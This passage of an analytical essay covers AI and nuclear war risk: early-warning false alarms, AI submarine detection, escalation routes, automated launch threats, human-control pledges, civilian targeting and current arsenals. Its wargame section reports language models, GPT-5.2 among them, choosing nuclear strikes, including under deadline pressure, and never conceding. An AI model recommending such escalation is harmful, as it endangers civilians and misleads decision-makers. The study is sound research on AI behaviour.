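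P(attack | alarm) = (a × s) / (a × s + f)

Suppose a is one in ten thousand and s is one in a hundred. The factor s represents Petrov's argument about the five missiles, so an adviser that ignored this argument would in effect set s to 1.

| Chance of a false alarm on any night | Estimate if the adviser ignores the number of missiles | Estimate if it takes the number into account |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 9% | 0.1% |
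| One in a million | 99% | 50% |

These inputs are invented, but they show how much the result depends on f, which nobody knew in 1983 because the system was so new. Designers who trusted their satellites would have set f very low, and the adviser would then have reported a percentage based on their mistake.

A modern AI adviser might do better, because it could check the angle of the sun, compare the signal with past reflections from clouds and point out that the radars had not confirmed the launch. Petrov had no time to do most of this. But the adviser could check for reflections only if somebody had thought of them in advance, and engineers who had thought of them could have corrected the satellites.

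On 9 November 1979, four years before Petrov's false alarm, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Petrov's rule about small attacks would have given the wrong answer here, because the apparent attack was large. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. An AI adviser that read only the central computer would have found the kind of attack that planners expected. Access to separate sensors would probably have helped it more than better reasoning about a single source.

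### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A government with a secure second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, can wait to find out whether a warning is false. The nuclear powers protect that capability largely by hiding weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers. AI could make hiding harder. Submarines make some noise and slightly disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and AI could help find them by combining thousands of sensor readings that mean little on their own. It could also track a missile launcher from one satellite photograph to the next. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, 2017) argued that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making nuclear forces more vulnerable to counterforce strikes, which target an enemy's weapons.

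Disarming a large nuclear power would require a nearly perfect attack. If an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each of ten submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35% chance of destroying them all. With a hundred mobile launchers and a 99% chance against each, its chance of destroying them all is 37%. In practice the chances would not be independent. One breakthrough in detection might expose every submarine, and one effective countermeasure might hide every launcher. The attacker also has to hit all its targets at nearly the same time, before the remaining ones can fire or move.

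Even a false belief that detection works could be dangerous. A government that thinks its submarines are no longer safe may disperse its weapons, let local commanders fire them without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. Each of these steps makes an accident more likely and looks to the other side like preparation for an attack.

In the extreme case, the government might fire first. Suppose it expects to lose 100 units if the enemy strikes first and nothing if neither side strikes. If it strikes first itself, it expects to lose 90, because the enemy would retaliate with its surviving weapons. Striking first reduces its expected losses only if it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90% likely. If it believes that AI has located most of the enemy's weapons, it might expect to lose only 40 by striking first, and the threshold falls to 40%. The enemy can make the same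 calculation, which makes its attack more likely and gives the government another reason to hurry. Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It develops over hours, faster than the fear of decline that motivates preventive war.

AI can also improve hiding and deception. Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may add to the fog of war, because the same methods that find patterns can help to fake them. A country could use AI to design decoys, generate false radio traffic or test which of its habits give its submarines away. The hider also has the easier task, since only a few of its weapons need to survive. The Cold War offers some support for this view. When American forces became good at tracking Soviet submarines, the Soviet navy responded by keeping many of its missile submarines near home, where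 it could protect them.

The argument that nuclear weapons can stay hidden seems stronger at sea than on land, where satellites can observe the roads and a small arsenal may have few hiding places. A government that deploys decoys also can't easily find out whether they have fooled anyone, so it may still fear losing weapons that are in fact safe.

### Six routes to escalation

Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke bring these dangers together in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023). Their chapter sets out six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

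1. **Automated decisions.** A state gives software some authority over launching nuclear weapons.
2. **Human decisions under pressure.** People keep that authority, but faster warfare and faster warnings leave them less time to think.
3. **Systems around nuclear command.** AI in intelligence or other supporting systems makes an error, and the error affects nuclear decisions.
4. **Bad information.** Forgeries and propaganda mislead leaders or inflame the public during a crisis.
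5. **Cyberattacks.** AI helps intruders to disrupt or corrupt the networks that control nuclear weapons, or makes their owners fear that this has happened.
6. **Strategic stability.** AI changes the wider military balance, for instance by threatening submarines, and gives states reasons to arm faster or shoot sooner.

The routes overlap, so adding up their separate probabilities would be a mistake. For example, a forged video might reach a leader through an AI summary when the submarines already seem vulnerable. Only one of the six routes requires anyone to hand a launch decision to a machine, and governments have the clearest reason to avoid that one.

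### Language models in a simulated crisis

Researchers can test part of this directly by seeing what language models choose when they play the leader. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The two fictional states resembled the superpowers around 1960. One had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army.

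On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The thirty options ranged from complete surrender, through protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Any nuclear option, including a threat, carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that escalated the action by one to three steps. The opponent saw the result but was not told it was an accident.

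| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which the model reached "tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached a strategic threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

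Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. It usually held back in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against another model, but it passed the tactical threshold in every game with one. In one scenario, two states competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and it chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

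All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario about an imminent enemy attack. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, in one game after choosing a final warning and in another after choosing a series of tactical strikes that it had described as "strictly limited to military targets".

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back off. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that the opponent had a chance to respond to, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

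Press accounts disagree about what the most widely quoted figure, 95%, measures. In its press release *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), King's College London uses the figure for signals and threats. In *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, Tom's Hardware interprets it to mean that a tactical weapon went off in 20 of the 21 games. Payne's paper reports both results: both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games, and 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use".

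The figure for signalling is sound. The figure for use is better read as an upper limit, because Payne counted every action that scored 450 or more, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are only threats to attack cities. At least one side reached 450 or more in 20 games, but some of those games may have involved only threats. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives lower figures, about 75% for tactical use and about half for strategic threats. These may be averages of the three models' separate rates (76% and 43%) rather than shares of all games.

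The game's rules and instructions help to explain the escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference in aggression, and a large enough lead ended the game. The scoring counted territory and military losses but not dead civilians. Threats against cities earned little until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave the players another reason to use one. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both sides read in their instructions that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that whoever hesitated would face annihilation. A human player who believed those instructions might well have fired too.

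No people played the same games, so the results cannot be used to judge whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave a US–China crisis scenario to language models and to national security experts and found the models more aggressive. That study is better evidence on this point, though the models were older. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the stories varied along with the deadlines, so the effect of the deadlines is hard to isolate.

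A government is also not much like a player choosing from a list. Its leaders fear for their own lives and families, officials argue with them or delay, and allies call them. Since 1945, governments have gone through several nuclear crises without using a nuclear weapon. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the 95% figure about P(K | A, W), the chance that a great-power war leads to the use of weapons of mass destruction against populations. The games are more informative for anyone choosing an AI adviser. A model that looks restrained in one test may recommend nuclear strikes when the prompt adds a deadline, and real crises often have deadlines. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in crises.

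### Threats that a machine would carry out

An enemy may not believe a leader who threatens nuclear war, because carrying out the threat would probably bring retaliation. The leader could make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a machine. If the missiles launch automatically once the enemy crosses a line, it no longer matters whether the leader would lose their nerve.

*Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automated launch systems make nuclear threats more effective, using survey experiments with British members of parliament and the British public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and made nuclear threats. One of the public samples was 800 people recruited online in September 2023. About half read a threat from an automated launch system, and the other half read a threat without automation. Automation could make the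 threat more credible and people more willing to back down, and the experiment with members of parliament supported the same conclusion.

Schwartz and Horowitz regard Britain as a hard test because it has its own nuclear weapons and could retaliate. They included the public because voters can limit what leaders do. In an earlier experiment they cite, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it.

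The respondents had nothing at stake, however, and they learned about the automated system from the survey itself. A real government would have to decide whether to believe its enemy's claim that nobody could stop the launch, and it might suspect a bluff or a hidden off switch.

Even if automated threats work more often than ordinary ones, they could make nuclear war more likely. Suppose an ordinary threat succeeds half the time, and when it fails, the leader carries it out one time in twenty. The chance of nuclear war is then 2.5%. An automated threat might succeed 80% of the time, but the machine would launch whenever the threat failed, so the chance of war would be 20%, eight times as high.

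In 1985, the Soviet Union put into service a partly automated system called Perimeter, widely known as the "Dead Hand". It was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and its links to the General Staff failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

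Perimeter could not work as the kind of threat that Schwartz and Horowitz studied, because the Soviet Union kept it secret. The system may have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway had less reason to act on a doubtful alarm like the one in 1983. But an accident or a limited attack could have set off the sensors and cut the links at the same time. The officers in the bunker would then have had to decide whether to launch with almost no information. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

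### Pledges of human control

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. This was the two countries' first joint statement on AI and nuclear weapons. For months beforehand, China had resisted American requests for nuclear talks. The statement did not define human control or say how either country could check on the other.

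A year later, on 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), as resolution 80/23. Member states demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, which covers far more than the decision to fire. They also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions.

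Every state with nuclear weapons either abstained or voted against the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), although its text quotes the pledge by the United States and China and a similar one by France and Britain. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the United States' vote against it to the Trump administration's wider opposition to international control of AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

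The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the time of the Asia-Pacific summit. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Global Times, 2026) reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It also announces a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but does not mention AI.

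The news report *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders made no arms-control commitments and gave no date for the dialogue. Vladimir Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. China's agreement to join is still notable because it has long argued that its arsenal is too small for formal nuclear talks with the United States and Russia. The dialogue could cover AI, but the three governments have not promised that it will.

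The Biden–Xi promise would leave most of the steps from sensor to launch uncovered, even if every nuclear power kept it. It applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, so AI could still produce the warning, assess the evidence and list the options. In 1983 a human was in charge, and the danger came from a false computer warning. Perimeter would arguably comply too, since officers in the bunker would make the final choice. The promise also doesn't limit AI that hunts for submarines or breaks into command networks, though either could frighten a government into firing early.

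Resolution 80/23 is broader because it covers command and communications as a whole, but it does not specify how much human control is enough. An officer with ninety seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control, but if the software has been right in every exercise, the officer will rarely have practised rejecting its recommendations.

A promise to require human approval for nuclear launches is hard to verify, because a launch system that requires approval looks the same from outside as one that does not. A government could also keep its promise for years and then remove the approval step during a crisis, if it feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond.

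## Why states kill civilians in war, and how AI could weaken the restraints

A government that keeps people in charge of every launch can still order them to kill civilians, and many governments have given such orders. The political scientist Alexander Downes estimates that between 43 and 54 million noncombatants died as a result of war in the twentieth century. Strachan points out in *Victims of War* (2008) that nobody knows the civilian losses of even the First World War to the nearest million, so Downes's range may be too narrow. Some of these noncombatants died by accident or from unintended hunger, but governments killed a great many on purpose.

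### Desperation and conquest

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006), a statistical analysis of wars between states from 1816 to 2003, found that states attack civilians out of desperation or to annex territory. When a war of attrition drags on, governments grow anxious to win and to limit their own losses, and attacking civilians seems like a way to do both. When an army means to keep the land it takes, it may kill or expel the people living there because they could endanger its soldiers during the war and rebel afterwards.

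The data cover 100 wars, according to *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. For each party, they give low, medium and high estimates of civilian deaths and record whether there is evidence that the government targeted civilians directly. Downes also counts strategies that fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers as targeting civilians, so the category includes the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War as well as massacres. The blockade is the main case study for the desperation theory.

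Several more familiar explanations did worse. In *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians*, a review of Downes's later book and one by Hugo Slim, Kinsella (2008) reports that neither the type of government nor cultural and racial difference explained the pattern. Downes thinks governments tend to call their enemies barbarous after the fighting has become severe, so hatred would be more a result than a cause. Kinsella finds this account of identity too simple. Voters don't reliably protect civilians either. In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes (2007) found that democracies kill more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and that in wars of attrition they kill at least about as many as autocracies do.

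None of these wars was an all-out war between nuclear powers, and the data leave out colonial wars. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald examined 193 cases of colonial war and found that three-quarters of the states involved targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in the other wars used for comparison. Scholars disagree about whether killing civilians helps to win a war, but a leader who believes it might help could still order it.

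### The bombing of Japan

The United States was winning, and hardly desperate in the ordinary sense, when it burned Japan's cities in 1945, but it wanted to save its own soldiers. American leaders were planning to invade Japan that November, expected heavy losses, and hoped that bombing would make the invasion unnecessary. American bombers had been attacking aircraft factories from high altitude, where cloud and strong winds spoiled their aim. On the night of 9–10 March, 279 of them flew low over Tokyo instead and dropped incendiaries, which burned about sixteen square miles of the city and killed perhaps 100,000 people. Over the next five months they burned more than sixty other cities, and then American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

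The United States burned Japanese cities and killed civilians to force a surrender, so it had no reason to continue once Japan surrendered. The bombing stopped, and the following year the American occupation authorities imported food to prevent a famine among the Japanese.

### The war plan of 1961

A government can also decide before a war begins that it will kill civilians. The first comprehensive American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP-62), took effect in 1961 and covered the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Its targets included almost every Soviet city of 50,000 people or more. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives the Joint Chiefs of Staff's June 1961 estimates of the deaths. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) projects the deaths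 in a war that began with a Soviet surprise attack.

| Deaths in millions | Soviet Union | China | United States | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIOP-62, full force | 108 | 104 | – | – |
| SIOP-62, forces on alert only | about 80 | – | – | – |
| War in 1966, military and urban targets | 65 | – | 75 | 115 |
| War in 1966, military targets only | 21 | – | 56 | 85 |

The Joint Chiefs put Soviet deaths under the full plan at 54% of 217 million people, which would be 117 million rather than 108 million. They also expected about 2.6 million deaths in Poland. The last two rows show that if both sides had spared the cities, American deaths would have fallen by only a quarter.

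The plan went into effect even though some of the people in charge disliked it. It assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that gets government documents declassified, President Eisenhower reportedly said that the plan frightened the devil out of him. The Archive also reports that the commandant of the Marine Corps objected to using a single target list for the whole Soviet and Chinese bloc, whether or not a given country had joined the war.

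In 1964, US planners reviewing the guidance for the nuclear war plan suggested using population loss as the main measure of success in destroying an enemy society, with damage to industry secondary, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China, Soviet Union* (2018). For China, they considered a target of killing 30% of the population, or 212 million people. They found that this would take "an exorbitant weight of effort", because 84% of Chinese people lived in the countryside and each weapon would achieve less once the thirty largest cities had been destroyed. They proposed to target those thirty cities instead, killing 30% of the urban population and destroying half the industrial floor space, which they thought would end China as a "viable" nation.

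Downes's theory fits this plan only loosely, because the planners were not yet fighting a war of attrition. They wanted retaliation terrible enough to deter an attack and, if deterrence failed, a postwar balance of power that favoured the United States. Neither aim required them to seek out and kill Chinese villagers.

Plans made in advance could still widen a war for no good reason. In March 1964 President Johnson approved instructions, code-named Furtherance, that let commanders attack the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc if a surprise attack cut them off from the president and his successors. This included China, even if China had done nothing. Johnson did not remove the provision until 1968, long after the split between Moscow and Beijing had become obvious. A government that wrote its retaliation plans into software could leave the same kind of mistake in place, with no commander to notice it.

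### A machine to kill everyone

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme form of deterrence in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine", a device costing perhaps $10 billion whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer and to sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

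The machine has attractions as a deterrent. An enemy who knew about it could gain nothing by attacking, however good its missiles or shelters, and could not hope that the American president would lose the will to retaliate. Kahn said a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine met most of these criteria well, but it was far from controllable.

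Kahn rejected the doomsday machine because even a very good deterrent can fail, and this one would kill too many people too automatically. If an ordinary nuclear war would kill 400 million people, a twentieth of humanity today, a machine that would kill everyone would have to make war less than a twentieth as likely to reduce the expected number of deaths. Nobody could test whether it had done so. Kahn reported that almost everyone who heard the idea rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who cared only about maximizing deterrence.

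The machine would also threaten allies and neutral countries, giving them a strong reason to sabotage it before it was finished. If two rivals each built one, any act that either machine treated as an attack would kill everyone. Better AI might make the computer less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, but a mistake would be just as deadly. The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest thing anyone is known to have built, but it left the final decision to officers and would have fired ordinary nuclear missiles.

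### People who refuse orders

In October 1962, American warships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba. The submarine had lost radio contact and carried a nuclear torpedo. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the captain and the political officer agreed to fire it. Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. Crew members later disagreed about how close the captain had come to firing.

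Most people obey orders to kill. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that massacred Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in 1942. Before the shooting, the commander allowed any of his nearly 500 men to step out if they did not feel up to it. About a dozen did so at once, and more dropped out after the shooting began. The others killed about 1,500 people that day. The refusals did not stop the massacre because the commander did not need every man, whereas Arkhipov's refusal mattered because the captain would not fire without his agreement.

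AI could reduce the number of people whose agreement a leader needs to carry out an attack. If an attack needs a hundred people, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing, and any one of them can stop it, it has a 13% chance of going ahead. If machines do the work of all but three, that chance rises to 94%. Nobody has yet observed this effect in a war. The calculation also leaves out that officers influence one another and that a leader can replace those who refuse.

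Civil conflicts offer a partial parallel. Chae argues in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts* that weak armies harm civilians because governments lose control of desperate soldiers and cannot tell whom to attack. A stronger army reduces that kind of killing, but it makes matters worse if the government wants civilians dead and would face few political consequences. Operator-aligned weapons would presumably have both effects. They would not loot or take revenge, so there would be fewer massacres that nobody ordered, but they would carry out those that were ordered. A country could build AI that refused such orders, but this would protect civilians only if the country kept the refusal in place even while losing a war.

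### What rulers need from a population

Governments have always needed people to grow food, make weapons, fight and pay taxes. Soldiers' deaths also tend to turn the public against a long war. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would remove this pressure, since a leader could attack without losing soldiers. Taxpayers would matter less too if machines produced most of a country's income. Oil income is an observed parallel. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that since about 1980, dictatorships with a large oil income have been less likely to become democracies. His finding is evidence that rulers with independent incomes answer to fewer people, but it does not show that they kill more people.

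The same technology would weaken one of Downes's two causes, the wish to save one's own soldiers. The United States burned Japanese cities partly to avoid losing soldiers in an invasion, and a country that could invade with robots would have less reason to do that. Killing an enemy's workers would also achieve less if machines ran its factories, so attackers might target power stations and datacentres instead. But autonomous weapons would not reduce the fear of defeat, which could be greater than usual in a war over AI.

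Most conquerors have also wanted living subjects to tax. Robots could remove this reason to spare people by doing their work. But AI surveillance might make a hostile population easier to police, so a conqueror would have less need to expel or kill it. We can only guess which effect would be larger. In either case, a conqueror that wants land for its own people has to leave it fit to live on, and has no reason to kill its own people or those in distant countries.

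### Retaliation, law and taboo

Fear of retaliation seems to have deterred states from using chemical weapons against enemies who could respond in kind. In the Second World War, Germany had thousands of tons of nerve agents but did not use them against the Allied armies, even as it lost. Yet it murdered millions of civilians who could not strike back, many of them in gas chambers. Italy had used poison gas in Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Japan used it in China, both against enemies who could not retaliate in kind. Historians give several reasons for Germany's restraint, but the pattern is hard to explain without fear of retaliation. AI would weaken this restraint if it enabled one side to find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons, or led a government to believe it could do so.

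Treaties seem to be a weaker restraint. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) studied all the wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians. Treaties may restrain states more when others can enforce them, as there is statistical evidence that states kill fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners have ratified such treaties. But a great power at war with another would probably have already lost much of its trade with the enemy's side.

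No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars attribute this partly to a taboo. Public support for the taboo may be weak. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) that a clear majority of Americans in a survey would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. The question was hypothetical, but the respondents' reasoning was close to the 1945 argument that bombing Japanese cities would save American soldiers' lives.

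Hendrycks and colleagues add that commanders could escape blame for war crimes by attributing them to faults in their automated systems. This is conjecture, but it is reasonable because prosecutors already find intent hard to prove. However, the systems' records might make it easier to establish who gave an order, if the victims or an honest court could obtain them.

### Risking extinction to avoid defeat

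These restraints matter less to a leader who thinks defeat is unbearable. Hendrycks and colleagues describe military leaders who believe that automating bioweapons research carries a 10% chance of leaking a deadly pathogen, which might cause extinction, while holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. Countries at war often think they are fighting for their existence, so rational leaders might accept "an otherwise unthinkable 10 percent chance of human extinction".

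To test this, let victory be worth 1, extinction 0 and defeat x. Let w be the chance that the new weapon brings victory, provided that it does not kill everyone. The leader takes the risk if

0.9 × (w + (1 − w)x) > 0.01 + 0.99x

| Chance that the weapon brings victory (w) | The leader takes the risk if defeat is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.44 |

When the weapon is decisive, the argument applies to any leader who thinks defeat is more than a tenth as bad as extinction. For most people in Japan and West Germany, life a decade or two after 1945 suggests that x, the value of defeat, was well over 0.9. For a leader who expected to hang, x could be close to zero, since defeat would also mean death. The argument therefore applies better to leaders who fear for their own lives than to their countries.

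The value of w also depends on the enemy, who can make the same calculation. If each side independently takes a 10% risk of causing extinction, the total risk rises to 19% and neither gains much of an advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about arms races in general and conclude that states have every reason to cooperate, although Fearon's commitment problem explains why they may fail to.

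The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. During the Manhattan Project, physicists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later recalled that they would accept a risk of at most about three in a million, while Hans Bethe maintained that there had been no real risk. Neither man remembered accepting anything near 10%, even in a race against Hitler. During the Cuban missile crisis, however, President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war "somewhere between one out of three and even". He and Khrushchev ran that risk even though neither country faced conquest, but they also made concessions to end it. Leaders seem able to tolerate a terrible risk while they believe they can still control it. No leader is known to have gone ahead with a plan that they believed had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

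### How everyone could die when nobody wants it

Killing everyone serves no war aim. A desperate government wants the enemy to surrender, a conqueror wants land, and even the planners of 1964 were content to leave most Chinese people alive. This is a strong objection to the idea of extinction through war. It leaves three possibilities: a leader with nothing left to lose might kill everyone on purpose, a threat to do so might fail and be carried out, or attacks meant to achieve something else might cause extinction as a by-product.

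Some leaders have preferred widespread destruction to defeat. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own industry, transport and supplies. In October 1962 Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Albert Speer and many local officials obstructed Hitler's order, and Khrushchev rejected Castro's advice. Obedient AI could make such a leader much more dangerous by replacing officials like Speer. But the leader would also need a weapon that could kill everyone, and would have to keep control of it while losing the war.

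The evidence for a failed threat is weaker. Almost everyone who heard Kahn's idea thought it was mad, and no state is known to have built such a machine.

Extinction as a by-product is the most credible of the three, because nobody has to want it or threaten it. SIOP-62 shows that officials will approve a plan without controlling, or even counting, all its effects. Its fallout would have exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits on radiation, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. The planners based their damage estimates on blast and left out fire. The Furtherance instructions spared Yugoslavia, but attacks on its neighbours could have exposed its people to severe radiation. Even so, the Joint Chiefs' estimate comes to about 215 million deaths, or 7% of the people then alive. The effects the planners left out would have had to kill thirteen times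 as many people to cause extinction.

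## Nuclear weapons and possible fusion weapons

Carrying out SIOP-62 might have killed many more people than the Joint Chiefs estimated, because smoke from the burning cities could have cooled the climate and ruined harvests around the world. Scientists did not study this danger closely until the early 1980s. It is now the main reason to think that a nuclear war could kill billions of people rather than hundreds of millions. Its severity depends on how many weapons would hit cities and how high the smoke would rise, which scientists still dispute.

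### Present arsenals

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. SIPRI (2026) gives these figures for each country:

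| Country | Deployed on missiles or at bomber bases | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
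| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

These are estimates, since governments keep the exact numbers secret. *Global Risk* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a page of the Federation of American Scientists, gives the same totals but a figure of 3,912 for deployed warheads. SIPRI gave that figure too for January 2025, before it reassessed Russia's deployments.

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons*. The total is still falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. But Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row. China added about 20 warheads that year. Kristensen and Korda think China could have at least as many intercontinental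 missiles as Russia or the United States by 2030, though far fewer warheads.

### After New START

Until 5 February 2026, the New START treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, which helps explain why the table shows more warheads than the limit. The treaty's expiry left the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century.

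Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023. He later offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to join. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both countries saw a need to start talks quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant cited a source who said there was no dialogue, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The three countries' presidents announced no arms-control talks at their Shenzhen summit in November.

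Both countries could now load more warheads onto the missiles and bombers they already have. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how many they could add:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 (800–900 in theory) | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

The United States could arm its bombers within days or weeks. Loading its submarines would take many months because they would have to return to port in turn, and putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. If both countries loaded their missiles and bombers to the maximum, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is highly unlikely, partly because a submarine crew whose missiles all carried eight warheads could not launch a smaller attack.

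These extra warheads already exist, so loading them would not change the size of the stockpiles. It would still make a war more dangerous, because an enemy could destroy a warhead in a storage bunker much more easily than one on a submarine at sea. More warheads would survive to reach their targets. Because the treaty's data exchanges have ended, each side also knows less about the other's forces and has more reason to plan for the worst.

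### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion kills through blast, heat and an initial burst of radiation, mostly within seconds, and through the fires that follow. In 2019, a group at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO that began with a single warning shot. In the simulation, about 34 million people died and 57 million were injured in the first few hours. The group did not count later deaths from fallout, untreated injuries or hunger.

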